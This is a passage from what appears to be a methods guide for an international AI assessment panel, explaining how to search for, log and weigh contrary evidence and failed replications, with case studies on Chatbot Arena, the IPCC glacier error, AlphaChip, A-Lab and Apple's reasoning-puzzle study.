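A developer can create the same bias by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site calculates each model's score from these votes. The paper reports that Meta had 27 unreleased variants on the site shortly before it launched Llama 4, and that developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they chose not to release.

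Random error alone gives such a developer an advantage. Suppose that all the variants have a true score of 1200, and that each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest measured score will be, on average, 1200 with one variant, 1206 with two, 1215 with 10, 1220 with 27 and 1222 with 50. For a given number of variants, the gain is proportional to the standard deviation, but it grows more slowly as variants are added. Once there are a few dozen variants, noisier scores therefore help the developer more than extra variants do.

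An error of 10 points is realistic for a model with fairly few votes. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of roughly 20 points either way. Four other models ranked between the copies.

LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but a developer who publishes the higher score is exploiting that noise. LMArena's stronger argument is that the gain is small. It estimated a gain of about 11 points from testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink to nothing as new votes came in after release.

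Singh and colleagues' estimates are much higher and are inconsistent with each other. A simulation in the body of the paper raises the best score by about 50 points with 20 variants, while a summary box gives about 100 points for only 10. Under the calculation above, those gains would require standard deviations of about 27 and 65 points, far more than the measurement error in their own experiment. The operators object in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the simulation mixes random error with real differences between variants, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. The operators are more convincing on how much noise distorts the scores.

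LMArena's answer is weaker on fairness between developers. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models in between. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference between the versions, and a developer who releases the better one has not misled anyone about it. But a reader who compares two companies may be comparing one company's best of 27 attempts with another's only attempt. The software developer Simon Willison complained that the operators' first public response did not address this kind of cherry-picking. LMArena says that any developer may test as many variants as its capacity allows, and that it published this policy in March 2024.

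LMArena also promised to label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in, if the developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. This would help, but a developer that tests 10 variants avoids the label and, in the calculation above, still gets about three-quarters of the advantage of one that tests 27.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the critics disclose that they work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard. The critics identified the private variants by asking the models who had made them, so some attributions may be wrong. The operators accused the critics of putting open models at only 8.8% of the leaderboard when the true share was 40.9%. In their paper, Singh and colleagues report that 8.9% of the data went to fully open-source models and 29.7% to open-weight ones. These add up to 38.6%, so this part of the dispute is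 mostly about how to label open models.

A panel that quotes a leaderboard score should find out how many variants the developer tested and whether the votes were cast after the release. If the developer won't say, the panel can describe the score as the best of an unknown number of attempts.

### Failures that have gone out of date

Leaving out results can also make AI look less capable than it is. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* presents a mathematical model of how scientific claims become accepted. In the model, false claims can pass for fact when negative results go unpublished, but the community almost never discards true ones, because publication favours positive results. The finding about true claims assumes that a claim's truth doesn't change. The claim that AI systems can do a certain task, however, may be false in 2024 and true two years later. If a panel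 then reports the 2024 failure and leaves out the later success, its readers will reject a true claim.

The earlier calculation shows how large this error can be. Suppose a reader gives even odds that current systems can do the task, then learns of one failed test. If the reader assumes the test used a current system, the probability falls to 30% (odds of 3 to 7). But if the tested model was so old that it would have failed either way, the result carries no information about current systems, and the probability should stay at 50%. If another team has since documented a success, that settles whether the task can be done, and the probability should be close to 100%. Omitting that success would mislead the reader more than omitting a dozen failures. For a claim about reliability, however, failures matter as much as successes. The same caution about dates applies to benchmark scores and to trials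 of software developers who used early-2025 coding tools.

Critics of AI can be selective too. The discussion of Chatbot Arena in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes Singh and colleagues' findings but omits the operators' reply, so a reader who relied on it would not learn that the operators dispute the size of the distortion.

Drafters can avoid most of these errors by giving the model and test date for every failure they cite and checking whether a newer system has since succeeded. If an earlier edition relied on an old failure to say what AI could not do, drafters should state in the new edition that later results have superseded that claim, since readers may still be acting on the old advice.

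## Searching for contrary results and recording the search

Reference lists and earlier reviews tend to leave out failed replications, so a panel has to search for them deliberately. Systematic reviewers in medicine already have a widely adopted guideline for reporting such searches, PRISMA, whose 2020 version has 27 items. Page, Moher and colleagues (2021) explain each item in *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*. They wrote mainly for reviews of health treatments but consider many of the items suitable for other reviews, and a panel on AI could use the ones on searching and excluded studies almost unchanged. Because PRISMA covers how a search is reported, a panel could follow it closely and still search badly, but readers would be able to see the flaws in the search.

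### The search

The drafter first lists every capability claim in the draft. For example, if the draft claims that an AI system reads chest X-rays as accurately as radiologists, the drafter records which version of the system, which diseases and which hospitals the claim covers, and what information the radiologists had. The drafter also decides what would count as contrary evidence, such as a test at another hospital in which the system missed clearly more disease than the radiologists did. Page and colleagues ask reviewers to state such criteria, including whether unpublished manuscripts qualify. If the panel settles the criteria before the search, its members will find it harder to invent reasons for dismissing an unwelcome study.

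The drafter then searches for the subject of the claim together with words such as "replication", "reanalysis", "comment", "correction" and "retraction". These words alone will miss a lot, because critics of AI results often write about "contamination", "data leakage" or "robustness", and medical researchers call a test on another hospital's patients "external validation". At least one search should therefore use only the name of the system and the task.

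A panel can also test its search terms. Page and colleagues describe a review of treatments for overactive bladder in which the reviewers built their search from five studies they already knew. They then tested it on those five and three more from other reviews, and it found all eight. A panel could do the same with failed replications its members already know about. It should also publish the full text of every search, because readers who see only one of several cannot spot mistakes in the others.

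Following citations forward means going through the later works that cite the original paper. This finds replications however they are worded, since a replication nearly always cites the study it repeats. If thousands of papers cite the original, the drafter can search among them for the contrary terms. Citation indexes cover blog posts and company reports poorly, so the drafter also needs to search the web for the paper's title.

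The panel should then write to known critics and to the original authors. Critics may know of tests that will soon be published. The authors may have heard from people who could not confirm the result, and a developer can say how many versions it tested before it published a score. When the IPCC's writing team could not get the papers on Himalayan glaciers that Hayley Fowler recommended, it could have asked her for them, since she had co-written two. The IPCC does not accept personal communications as sources, and a panel on AI should likewise treat the replies as leads. If a critic says a test failed, the panel still needs a document that others can read.

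Finally, the panel sets and publishes a date after which it takes no new evidence. Page and colleagues want reviewers to give the date they last searched each source. One review they quote reports a database search in December 2017 and an update in May 2019. A panel should also repeat its searches just before the cut-off, and apply the date equally to favourable and contrary results. If it includes a model launched in the last week but excludes a critique from the same week, it has biased its evidence.

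### The log

The log lists what the search found and what the panel did with it. The EQUATOR Network's *16b. Study selection* advises reviewers to cite studies that might seem to qualify but that they excluded, and to explain why. Listing potentially relevant studies that they could not obtain is also useful. Most of this can go in an online supplement, but contentious exclusions belong in the report itself. *PRISMA 2020 flow diagram* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) provides a template for the totals, with a separate count for each reason for exclusion.

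A log for the chest X-ray claim might look like this. The entries are invented.

| What the search found | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A test of the same version on 4,000 images from another hospital, in which it missed more disease than radiologists did | Included | Tests the claim directly |
| A test of a version two years older | Left out | Tests a different system |
| A widely shared blog post showing 30 images that the system misread | Left out, with an explanation in the report | The writer chose the images because the system had failed on them |
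| A letter arguing that the radiologists in the original study were too inexperienced | Included as dissent | Has no new data but challenges the comparison |
| A conference paper whose authors did not answer two requests for a copy | Not obtained | The panel could not read it |

The reasons for excluding a study have to be specific. Page and colleagues object to the phrase "no relevant outcome data", for example, because readers cannot tell whether the researchers never measured the outcome or measured it but did not report it.

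Searching for contrary results and logging the search probably takes less time than a busy panel would expect. If a report makes 100 capability claims and each takes three hours, the total is 300 hours, or seven and a half hours for each of the UN panel's 40 members. Disputed claims will take longer. A panel that cannot do this for every claim should start with those in its summary, which most readers will see.

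### The Himalayan glacier error

The IPCC's false statement about Himalayan glaciers shows how an error can go uncaught when nobody traces a claim to its origin. In *Anatomy of IPCC's Mistake on Himalayan Glaciers and Year 2035*, Banerjee and Collins (2010) compared the passage with the documents it came from. The oldest is a 1996 paper by the glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov, who expected the total area of glaciers outside the polar regions to shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350. In April 1999 the Indian magazine *Down to Earth* printed these figures in an article on the Himalaya but gave the year as 2035.

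The same article cited a study by an international commission as predicting that the Himalayan glaciers would very likely disappear by 2035. It then quoted the glaciologist Syed Iqbal Hasnain, who said this might happen even sooner. Hasnain was the only credited author of the study, so one source looked like two. The study was never published, and nothing in it resembles the magazine's quotation.

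The IPCC's passage matches the magazine article almost word for word, but the writing team cited a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF. WWF had relied on a June 1999 *New Scientist* article, whose author had interviewed Hasnain. According to *The Hindu*, that article quoted Hasnain as saying the glaciers would vanish within 40 years.

MIT Technology Review's *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010) gives *New Scientist* as the source of the date. Banerjee and Collins have better evidence that the source was *Down to Earth*, because they found the same arithmetical mistake there and in the IPCC's table. The Pindari glacier retreated 2,840 metres in the 121 years to 1966, or about 23 metres a year. Both tables give about 135 metres a year, the result of dividing by 21 instead of 121. WWF had the correct figure. Banerjee and Collins suggest that an IPCC author added the WWF citation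 after a reviewer complained that the section had only one reference, but they call this speculation.

Checking the WWF report would have shown that it did not contain the figure of 500,000 square kilometres. Himalayan glaciers cover about 33,000 square kilometres, roughly a third of the area they were supposed to shrink to in the passage. Listing the claims separately would also have exposed a contradiction, since the glaciers disappear by 2035 in one sentence and keep a fifth of their area in the next.

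A record of replies to reviewers is of little use unless somebody checks it against the final text. The second draft of the section on Himalayan glaciers drew 12 comments from experts and four from governments. The writing team said it had made revisions in response to eight of them, but Banerjee and Collins found that in five of those cases the final text was unchanged. One reviewer pointed out that a table cited as proof that Himalayan glaciers were retreating faster than any others listed only Himalayan glaciers. The team replied "Revised the section" and changed nothing. The InterAcademy Council records that the Indian government, commenting on the summary for policymakers, called the conclusion "very drastic" and wanted it either referenced or deleted. The team reworded the summary but left the claim in the chapter.

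Another IPCC working group had the right expertise and had covered glaciers in detail. Georg Kaser, a lead author in that group, says he warned the IPCC about the paragraph in 2006. He told MIT Technology Review that the error would have been noticed if even one of his group's glaciologists had read the other group's report carefully.

The passage stood for nearly three years before the IPCC admitted, in January 2010, that it had not properly applied its own standards of evidence (IPCC, 2010). Carbon Brief's *Glaciergate a year on* describes this as the only substantial mistake that close scrutiny had found in the 938-page report. That is a good record for a document of this size, but the IPCC's reputation still suffered.

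The IPCC made its first decisions on reform in October 2010, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–14 October 2010* (2010). In May 2011 it rewrote its rules on sources, and newspapers and magazines are now generally not valid sources of scientific information. It also decided that reviews should cover the whole report, and that where one working group's text overlaps another's field, authors from the other group should check it.

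The cross-check is probably the most useful of these changes, because it addresses the gap that Kaser described. The rule on magazines would not have prevented the error, since the IPCC had cited WWF, and reports by organisations are still acceptable if authors verify them. The labelling rules became weaker. The old ones required a note beside each source that had not been peer reviewed, though the InterAcademy Council found few such notes and wanted the IPCC to enforce the requirement. The new rules put all sources in one list and do not mention a label. Reason's *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's Loose Relationship with Peer-Reviewed Science*, a hostile account, reports that an IPCC committee had judged labelling "impractical".

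### Tracing documents to their origin

A panel can map its evidence by asking, for each document, who made the measurement, whose system or data they used, and who paid them or gave them access. If the writers measured nothing themselves, the drafter follows their references back to someone who did. Documents that lead back to the same measurement count as one source. In PRISMA, Page and colleagues call the investigation a "study" and any document about it a "report", and one study can have many reports. In the glacier case, *Down to Earth*, *New Scientist* and WWF all predicted that the ice would disappear, but all three predictions lead back to Hasnain, who has since disclaimed the date, and none was based on a measurement.

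Publications about AI often repeat a result from a single source. A developer announces a score when it launches a model and repeats it in a technical report. A newspaper covers the launch, a consultancy quotes the newspaper, and a research group adds the score to a chart of progress. A panel that cites all five has one source. If the developer or a business partner later runs a different test, the panel has a new measurement but still cannot say that anyone without a stake in the result has confirmed it.

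Counting references is a poor substitute for this work. In the reference list of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, at least seven works appear under more than one number, and one OECD report has three. These slips are harmless, but they make the evidence look broader than it is. The panel's chart of benchmark results shows the "best published score" from a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. To map the evidence behind that chart, a drafter would have to find out who ran each test. The references behind the panel's passage on software flaws need the same check.

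### Claims that rest on developer evidence alone

Some panels may want a rule against making capability claims on developer evidence alone. A developer chooses the tasks, the elicitation and the results it publishes, and it profits when the system looks good. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI observes that the companies under evaluation largely design the methods for testing safety. When a panel repeats a company's figure without attribution, readers will reasonably assume that someone independent has checked it.

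The main objection to a strict rule is that often only the developer has access to a system. A panel would have to stay silent about the newest systems until outsiders could test them, and governments may need advice most during that time. Outside testers can also get weaker performance from a system than its developer does, so a panel that waits for their results may underestimate what the system can do. Developers sometimes publish results that embarrass them, such as failures in their own safety tests. It would be unreasonable to ignore these results, although a company's warning that its model is dangerous may also advertise the model's capabilities.

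The rule works better if it depends on what outsiders can check. If a developer announces that its model has proved a theorem or found a flaw in a program, mathematicians can check the proof and the program's maintainers can confirm the flaw without using the model. Believing that the proof or flaw exists then no longer depends on trusting the developer. Outsiders can't check claims about reliability, cost or superiority over other systems in the same way, because they can't see the failed attempts or know how hard the developer tried with its rivals' models.

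When no outside group has tested a developer's result, a panel that cites it should name the developer as the source in the same sentence, state that lack of testing, and avoid basing further conclusions on the result. Some readers will still remember only the number, but banning such results from the report would leave them with only the company's own announcement.

Some outside evaluators get access to a system from its developer. Their results count as independent if they chose the tests and could publish without the developer's approval. The log should record those terms.

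### Preprints, blog posts and company reports

Even in climate science, assessments use a lot of material that wasn't published in journals. The InterAcademy Council cites an analysis of 14,000 references in the IPCC's Third Assessment Report. Peer-reviewed articles made up 84% of the references on physical science, 59% of those on impacts and 36% of those on ways to limit climate change. A panel on AI will depend on non-journal material at least as much, so it needs a routine for handling it.

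For a preprint, the drafter should record the version and check whether the authors later changed the result or withdrew the paper. Companies and bloggers can edit or delete a page, so the drafter should save a dated copy. The IPCC does something similar with sources that are not publicly available. Its authors hand in a copy, reviewers can ask to see it, and the secretariat keeps it after publication.

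The drafter then checks every document for which version of the model the writers tested, what prompts and tools they used, how many times they ran the test, and whether readers can see the outputs. If a company's report omits these details, the panel should trust it no more than an anonymous blog post with the same gaps.

The volume of work is a bigger difficulty than its format. According to the InterAcademy Council, the IPCC had about 19,000 relevant publications to consider from 2001 to 2005, nearly four times as many as from 1991 to 1995. Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026) that the preprint server arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October 2026. Only some of these papers concern AI, because arXiv also covers physics, mathematics and other fields, but reading every abstract from that month at one minute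 each would take about 700 hours. Searching claim by claim avoids most of this reading.

### Screening with AI

AI tools can shorten the work further. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that AI-assisted literature screening may have cut workloads by roughly 60% in some research settings. That figure measures time saved, but a panel looking for contrary results also needs to know which studies the tools missed.

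A tool can rank the most promising records first, or it can remove records before any human reads them. Page and colleagues warn that reviewers who stop reading partway down a ranked list may miss relevant studies, because it is hard to know when it is safe to stop. They add that a classifier, a program that learns from examples how to sort records, suits only the kind of record it was built for. A classifier trained on the papers a panel already cites could learn the vocabulary of favourable studies and rank critical ones low.

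Even a screening tool's small error rate matters because there are few contrary results to find. Suppose a tool keeps 95% of the relevant records and the literature contains four failed replications of a claim. If the errors are independent, the tool has a 19% chance of missing at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁴). Checking a sample of the rejected records does not help much. If the tool rejects 10,000 records and reviewers find nothing relevant in a random 300, they can be 95% confident only that it has rejected fewer than about 100 relevant ones.

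Automated tools are safer for adding records to a search than for removing them. A language model can suggest search terms that the drafters overlooked, check full papers for failed tests that the abstracts omit, and recheck records that humans rejected. If it flags something irrelevant, a drafter loses a few minutes. When there are so many records that a panel has to let a tool reject some, Page and colleagues ask reviewers to name the software and its version, describe how they used it, and report how many records it removed before screening.

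A panel assessing an AI system may be using a tool made by the company that built the system. The panel can reduce the risk this creates by running the same records through another company's model and having a person read every record for which the two give different results.

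## Deciding what a failed replication refutes

A drafter who finds a failed replication still has to work out how much of the original claim it contradicts, which is sometimes none.

### What each kind of claim can survive

Suppose a company reports that its model found an unknown flaw in a web browser, and ten other teams then run the model on the same code and find nothing. The company made an existence claim, which failed attempts cannot refute. But if the browser's maintainers discover that the reported flaw is not a flaw, or that an engineer had shown the model where to look, the claim fails without another run. A drafter who doubts an existence claim should therefore check the original evidence before counting failed attempts. The panel should still mention the ten failures, because some readers would otherwise assume that the model finds such flaws regularly.

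One documented success refutes the claim that AI systems cannot do something, even if a thousand failures support it. But the success has to meet the conditions in the claim. If researchers claim that a model cannot multiply two ten-digit numbers without a calculator, a success with a calculator does not refute the claim.

A single success by another system also refutes a claim that only one system can do a task, which is why AISLE's tests of open-weight models are relevant to the UN panel's passage about software flaws. A claim that one system is better than another is harder to refute. One success by the other system isn't enough, since a weaker chess player still wins some games, and the critic has to put similar effort into testing both systems.

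Testing a claim about reliability requires repeated measurement. If a developer says that its system succeeds 90% of the time, one failure does not refute the claim. Five failures in 20 attempts are much stronger evidence against it, since a system with that success rate would fail at least five times in 20 only about 4% of the time. Similarly, one disappointing model does not refute a claim about a trend, because several later models could still confirm it.

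A system's real-world effects depend on who uses it and where, so researchers should measure them in several places. A trial that finds no benefit in one hospital refutes a claim that the system helps hospitals in general, but not a benefit measured in another hospital. The panel should then say where the benefit has appeared and where it has not.

### When a replication has failed

Researchers judge replications by several criteria, and a replication can fail one and pass another. In an invented study, 40 people attempt a task with an AI assistant and 40 attempt it without one. Of those with the assistant, 24 (60%) succeed, compared with 14 (35%) of those without it. The difference is 25 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval (the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data) is about 4 to 46 points. Because the interval excludes zero, the result is statistically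 significant. Three other teams then repeat the study.

| Replication | People per group | Success with and without the assistant | Difference in points (95% interval) | Significant? | Overlaps the original interval? | Small-telescopes test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50% and 40% | 10 (−12 to 32) | No | Yes | Too noisy to judge |
| B | 100 | 42% and 40% | 2 (−12 to 16) | No | Yes | Too small for the original to have detected |
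| C | 1,000 | 41% and 35% | 6 (2 to 10) | Yes | Yes | Too small for the original to have detected |

If a replication counts as failed whenever its result is not significant, A and B both fail. That is unfair to the original study in the case of A, because a study of this size would miss significance about a third of the time even if the true difference were exactly 25 points.

Checking whether the intervals overlap is too lenient here, because the original study was so imprecise that hardly any later result could contradict it. All three replications pass, including B, which found almost no difference.

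Uri Simonsohn proposed a third criterion in *Small telescopes* (2015). It compares the replication's result with the effect that the original study would have had only a 33% chance of detecting, which is about 17 points in this example. If the result is significantly smaller, the original study was too small to detect such an effect reliably, so its finding was poor evidence even if some effect exists. The results of B and C are significantly below 17 points, but A's is not. The 33% threshold is a convention, but the test distinguishes replications that found little from those that were too small to find much. As a rule of thumb, Simonsohn suggests that a replication have about 2.5 times as many participants as the original, or 100 per group here.

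According to *Performing Small-Telescopes Analysis by Resampling*, a replication supports the original only if its effect is both significant and large enough for the original study to have detected. C meets the first condition but not the second. It is the most useful of the three to a panel because it shows that the assistant helps, but only about a quarter as much as the original study reported. Calling C simply a success or a failure would hide this. A panel that calls a replication failed should state its criterion and both effect sizes.

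### Whether both teams tested the same thing

Two studies of AI can also disagree because they differ in a detail that affects the result. Before treating a failed replication as evidence against a claim, the drafter should compare the studies on the following points.

| Point to compare | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version | A test of an older or smaller version is a test of a different system |
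| Elicitation | The same model may score differently with other prompts, tools or agent software |
| Computing budget | A model that runs out of time or output space gets the same zero as one that cannot do the task |
| Test contamination | If only the original questions were in the training data, a lower score on new ones is evidence against the claim |
| Scoring | Answer keys contain mistakes, and some scoring programs reject correct answers in an unexpected format |
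| Independence | Either team may sell the system, compete with it or depend on the developer for access |
| The original authors' view | If they agreed beforehand that the design was faithful, they cannot easily dismiss the result later |

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right when it could search the web. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had set the problems, those experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. With the solutions corrected, all the disputed answers were right. If the researchers had published their first scores, they would have reported correct answers as failures.

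Graders are most likely to make such mistakes on hard problems, which few people can check. A panel that cites a failure on expert-level work should find out whether anyone re-examined the answers marked wrong. Rechecking those answers alone can only raise the score, so the team should also recheck a sample of the answers it marked right.

Other results from the same test are easy to misread. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored nothing on one problem because it kept reaching its output limit, although it solved the same problem in a separate run without web search. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, got 21 problems right with web search and 26 without. Chandra and colleagues attribute this five-problem gap largely to a single sign error, which the model made early in a set of linked problems and carried through the rest. They also ran each agent only once in each condition. If the problems are a fair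 sample of such work, a score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to nearly 100%, so a second team's score of 46 would not be a failed replication.

Assessors should weigh the original authors' opinion carefully, because nearly any author can find some difference between two studies after an unwelcome result. Their objection is much stronger if the original paper had already said that the missing step was important. Whether it had was the central question in the dispute over Google's chip-placement method.

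### Google's chip-placement method

Chip designers have to decide where to put large components, such as blocks of memory. In June 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that an AI system could do this in under six hours. They said its layouts were as good as or better than those of human experts on power use, performance and area. The system, later named AlphaChip, improves by trial and reward, a method called reinforcement learning. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the work, made further comparative claims, measuring the system against a placement program called RePlAce and against simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and tends to keep the ones that help.

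Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, tested the method twice. In their first study, a 2023 conference paper, they concluded that simulated annealing and human designers did better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that the critics had not run the published method. They said the critics had used 26 processes to gather practice runs instead of Google's 512, used 8 graphics processors instead of 16, stopped training too early, and tested older types of chip. Their main objection was that the critics had skipped pre-training, in which the system practises on other chip designs first. Google had pre-trained its system for 48 hours on 20 blocks.

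The objection about pre-training was good. Goldie and colleagues point out that the word "pre-train" appeared 37 times in the *Nature* paper, so they had not invented its importance afterwards. In one of the paper's experiments, a system without pre-training took 48 hours to approach the quality that the pre-trained one reached in six. But Cheng and colleagues had some excuse for omitting it, because Google had written in the instructions for its public code that training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than the published ones. The first study was therefore a reasonable test of the version those instructions described, but it could not refute a claim about the pre-trained system.

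The two sides also disagree about whether the replicators consulted Google adequately. Cheng and colleagues thank Google engineers for answering their questions from April 2022 onwards. Goldie and colleagues say that those engineers had warned Cheng's team about the lack of computing power, and that nobody asked the *Nature* paper's corresponding authors to check the study's design.

A panel should treat Igor Markov's critique, published in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2024, as dissent and not as a third replication, because according to Goldie and colleagues it contains no original data. They say it relies on the first study by Cheng's team and an unpublished one from inside Google. They add that Markov co-authored the unpublished study and did not disclose this, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. Markov also alleged cherry-picking and other misconduct,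 which the Google researchers deny. By their account, *Nature* investigated, found that little needed correcting, and published an addendum in September 2024 upholding the paper. This is evidence against the charge of misconduct, but it does not show how well the method works on chips outside Google.

Cheng and colleagues then reran the test with the objections in mind, in a study that a journal accepted in December 2025. They started from the pre-trained model that Google had released in August 2024, used 256 practice processes and trained it for twice as long as recommended. They also added designs for more modern chips. They kept 8 graphics processors because Google researchers had recommended that number in a later paper. On the one test design that Google had made public, their run of the pre-trained model scored 0.761 on cost, where lower is better, compared with 0.787 in Google's published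 run. This is good evidence that they were now running the method properly.

The results still favoured the older methods overall. Simulated annealing reached a lower value of the cost function than the pre-trained AlphaChip in six of nine test cases and produced shorter wiring in seven. AlphaChip did better on one measure of timing in five cases according to the paper's table, though the text says six. On the two larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six cases. AlphaChip also needed far more computing. On one design it used about 21,500 processor-hours, counting each graphics processor as ten ordinary ones, while annealing used about 900.

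The difference in cost is not due to luck, at least on the design where the researchers repeated their runs. Nine runs of AlphaChip without pre-training averaged 0.949 and ten runs of annealing averaged about 0.925, each with a standard deviation of 0.010. The pre-trained version scored 0.950 in its only run on that design. But cost is an estimate that the system uses during training, and the researchers found that it correlates only weakly with the quality of the finished chip, so the wiring and timing results deserve more attention.

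Cheng and colleagues list ten criticisms of their first study and judge that they have dealt with all of them. As of November 2025, they knew of no published, successful outside reproduction of the *Nature* results. Google's evidence comes mostly from its own chips. Goldie and colleagues report that another Google team replicated the results, and that Google used 10, 15 and then 25 AlphaChip layouts in successive generations of its AI processors. They also say that in a blind internal comparison on 20 blocks, the method beat one commercial tool by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with a few ties. Outsiders cannot check this because the designs are private. The critics are not disinterested either, since one of them, Andrew Kahng, helped to create RePlAce, which the *Nature* paper claimed to beat.

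The claim that reinforcement learning can produce layouts good enough for real chips is well supported, since Google has little reason to build expensive processors with bad layouts. The claim that it generally outperforms older methods does not hold on the public designs. Whether it outperforms them on Google's own chips is unresolved.

### The A-Lab materials claim

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues in Berkeley first published *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* in 2023. It describes A-Lab, where robots mix and heat powders and software identifies the products from the way they scatter X-rays (X-ray diffraction). The team reported 41 new materials from 58 targets in 17 days, and 43 after some human intervention.

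In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the team's own diffraction data for all 43 materials and concluded that none was new. They did not make the materials again, so their work is closer to a reproduction than to a replication. It could still refute the claim, because the claim depended on the software having identified the products correctly.

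Leeman and colleagues believed that A-Lab's software had misidentified most of the products. About two thirds were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal at random. The software had predicted versions in which each element has its own position. X-ray diffraction cannot always distinguish the two, especially when the atoms have similar numbers of electrons. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a new material must show that known compounds do not explain the data equally well. The software correctly identified a smaller number of products, but these were already known, including three that other researchers reported after A-Lab's reference data were compiled.

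The Berkeley team responded in 2026 with *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say that by "new" they had meant new to their prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They reanalysed the data by hand and found that the platform had been right about 36 of the 40 reported successes, while the other four were inconclusive. They also removed a compound that they had mistakenly included in the training data. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the amended result as 36 compounds from 57 targets, which lowers the success rate from 71% to 63%. The original paper is now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, without the word "novel".

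The correction does more to settle whether the materials were new than whether they were correctly identified. Nobody now defends the claim that A-Lab made 41 materials new to science, which is how most readers would have understood the original title. But Leeman and colleagues thought most of the identifications were wrong, while the Berkeley team stands by 36. *Nature* had reviewers check the new analysis, so it deserves more weight than authors' ordinary replies to critics. A panel can say that the laboratory ran its experiments automatically and, on the corrected analysis, made most of its targets, but it should not cite A-Lab as evidence that AI discovers new materials.

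The drafter must also check that a critique concerns the claim in the report. The chemists Cheetham and Seshadri found little evidence that the materials in GNoME, a Google DeepMind database of computer predictions, were new, credible and useful. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* points out that their critique is about those predictions, not A-Lab's experiments.

### Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

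Negative claims need the same scrutiny as positive ones. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, fail completely once problems become complex enough. They tested the models on four kinds of puzzle that they could make steadily harder, and analysed 25 attempts per model at each size. Most of the models could use up to 64,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, and none could use programming tools.

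One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A tower of n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which need 31 moves, but models began to fail at around seven or eight, which need 127 and 255. Giving them the algorithm did not help. Models also began to write less as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, though they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

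Critics objected that the test caused some of these failures. With 15 disks, the shortest solution has 32,767 moves, each consisting of three numbers. A limit of 64,000 tokens allows fewer than two tokens per move, so no model could have written out the answer. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that when critics instead asked several models for a short program that prints the solution, the models were highly accurate with 15 disks and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. The critics call these tests preliminary.

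The scoring also had a problem. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under certain restrictions. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some versions had no solution. The Apple researchers scored lists of moves, so a model that correctly said the puzzle was impossible would have received no credit.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped towers of more than 12 disks and river crossings with six or more pairs. They maintained that their main finding still held, because the models failed long before they ran out of space. With eight disks, the first mistake came at around move 40 of 255. The models also failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. The researchers had excluded programs because they wanted to test whether models could carry out the reasoning themselves.

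This answers the objection about output limits well, but the conclusion about reasoning is still too broad. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, with independent errors, will complete 31 moves in 73% of attempts, 255 moves in 8% and 1,023 moves almost never. Its accuracy collapses as the tower grows even though its ability at each step has not changed. The Apple researchers saw the same collapse when they tested one model with random sampling turned off, but a model can make mistakes without randomness. Such small errors do not explain River Crossing, where a model that is 99% accurate at each step would finish 11 moves about 90% of the time.

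The critics' programs do not refute the finding either, because writing a program is a different task from listing every move, but they do refute the stronger reading that the models had no idea how to solve a large tower. The finding still supports a narrower claim about how well models from early 2025 carried out long sequences of steps without tools. It is little evidence about systems available at the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra's 49 correct physics calculations required long chains of work, though it had the kind of tools that the Apple researchers excluded.

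### Wording the outcome

After deciding what a contrary result refutes, the drafter can usually tell the reader in one sentence. The examples below use the three disputes.

| Outcome | When to use it | Form of words |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | The evidence for the claim was wrong, or a later result contradicts it under the same conditions | "A-Lab did not make 41 materials new to science, as first reported: its developers now count 36, and say only that these were new to their prediction platform." |
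| Narrowed | Part of the claim survives | "Reasoning models from early 2025 often failed to write out long puzzle solutions without tools, but this does not show that they could not solve such puzzles in other ways." |
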